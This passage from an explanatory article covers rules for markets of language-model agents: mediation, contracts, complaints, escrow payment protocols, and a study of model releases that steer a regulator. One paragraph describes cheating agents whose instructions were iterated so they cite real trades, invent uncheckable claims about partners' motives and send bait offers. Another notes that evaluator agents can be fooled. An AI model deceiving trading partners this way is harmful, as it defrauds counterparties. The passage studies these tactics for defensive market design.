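| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation earned honest agents 29% more than communication alone. The agents proposed and voted on rules for a neutral program, the mediator, and could then hand any trade to it. If both sides did so, the mediator carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Handing over a trade was free, so an agent gave up only the chance to cheat. Mediation's lead was 13% before the scripted cheats arrived and 44% in the last 50 rounds.

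Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market with cheating agents that ran on the same language model, and rewrote the cheats' instructions six times. The most effective version cut honest agents' points by 13.3%, to 1,350. These cheats cited real trades from the public record and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also sent many bait offers. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, but the mediated trades that took place remained safe.

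These figures come from one run for each market and each attack. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' points by 14%, about as much as the strongest version lowered them (13.3%). Ng and Shen attribute the rise to extra trade from the clumsy cheats, but it could also be chance, in which case some of the 13.3% loss could be too. The other seven markets faced only the scripted cheats, so the comparison between rules doesn't cover the cleverer ones.

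The mediator's task was also easy because every unit of a good was identical. A mediator for used cars would have to judge whether the car matched its description. It would not prevent a bad price, because in a fair exchange it only carries out the terms the agents proposed.

A marketplace can go further and replace bargaining between agents with central rules that pair participants, such as workers and employers, based on their ranked preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared such rules with free negotiation. The rules generally produced more efficient pairings and fewer cases in which two participants preferred each other to their partners. Under two of the rules, language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But agents were not always more honest under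 rules that make honesty the best strategy in theory than under rules that don't.

### Who bears the loss when an agent cheats?

Two of the markets in Ng and Shen's simulation had liability rules, and both did worse than communication alone. Under the contract rule, an agent that failed to deliver owed its victim 6 points, twice the value of a unit. Agents were reluctant to sign contracts and completed 2,717 trades over the run, compared with 12,563 with communication alone. They broke 21.3% of the contracts that fell due.

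Under the complaints rule, a victim gave up 1 point to file and received 3 if the adjudicator agreed. If the adjudicator rejected the complaint, the victim lost 2 more points. Filing therefore gained 2 points or lost 3 overall, so it was worthwhile only if the victim thought its chance of winning was above 60%. Defectors rarely faced a complaint. A penalty helps only if victims file complaints, whereas mediation prevents the loss.

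Payment protocols for agents also tend to focus on prevention. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which a buyer agent and a seller agent sign their terms, and the protocol holds the payment and the goods in escrow. A separate evaluator agent decides whether the goods meet the terms. If they do, the protocol pays the seller, and if not, it refunds the buyer. ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in March 2026, builds on the same three roles of buyer, seller and evaluator. The evaluator is a new target for attack, because a seller who can fool it gets paid for bad goods.

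An evaluator can deter cheating without catching every fake. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, a seller with $18 to spend could make a profit of $54 from nine fakes or $16 from four genuine products. If escrow refunded the buyer of every fake that the evaluator caught, and the seller lost its production costs, selling fakes would be less profitable than selling genuine products once the evaluator caught more than 53% of them.

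Other protocols leave more of the risk with the buyer. With x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, a server answers a request for paid data with payment instructions, and the agent pays and asks again. If the data turns out to be worthless, the agent has already paid for it. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues judged the Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and Tempo, to be the most mature protocol, with a live system that can hold funds in escrow for pay-as-you-go services. ERC-8183 was still a draft under review.

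Escrow determines who gets the money it holds, but it can't cover a loss larger than that sum, such as the damage from a stolen password. The victim would have to recover the rest under a contract or through the courts.

### When a new model changes the rules

The rules themselves can become a target. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, model a regulator that chooses the rules of a market to make outcomes as fair as possible. In bargaining, it scores each split of the money by

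fairness = 1 − 4 × (Alice's share − 0.5)²

so an even split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. In their main example, two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to bargain for them:

1. With four models available, the regulator picks rules that score 1.00. Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50.
2. Alice releases a fifth model, which either side may use. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would drop to 0.976.
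3. The regulator switches to different rules, which score 0.990.
4. Under the new rules neither side uses the fifth model, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

One party can gain from a new model that nobody uses if its availability leads the regulator to change the rules. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. Using a benchmark of 80,100 simulated games between 13 language models, they calculated what would happen when each model was added to every possible set of the others. In up to about three in ten of the cases where one party gained and the other lost, nobody used the new model and the regulator had changed the rules.

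Letting the regulator ban models made the effect more common at first. In bargaining, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6% when the regulator could ban one model, because a new release could now change its choice of ban as well as rules. The rate eventually fell as the regulator could ban more models.

The study doesn't show that anyone has manipulated a real market this way. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, and its regulator knows how every pair of models would behave under every set of rules. It also doesn't model Alice's decision to release, so it doesn't show how often a company would find the trick worthwhile. A marketplace that changed its rules less readily would be harder to steer, but it would often be using outdated rules. After 43 to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best by the regulator's measure.
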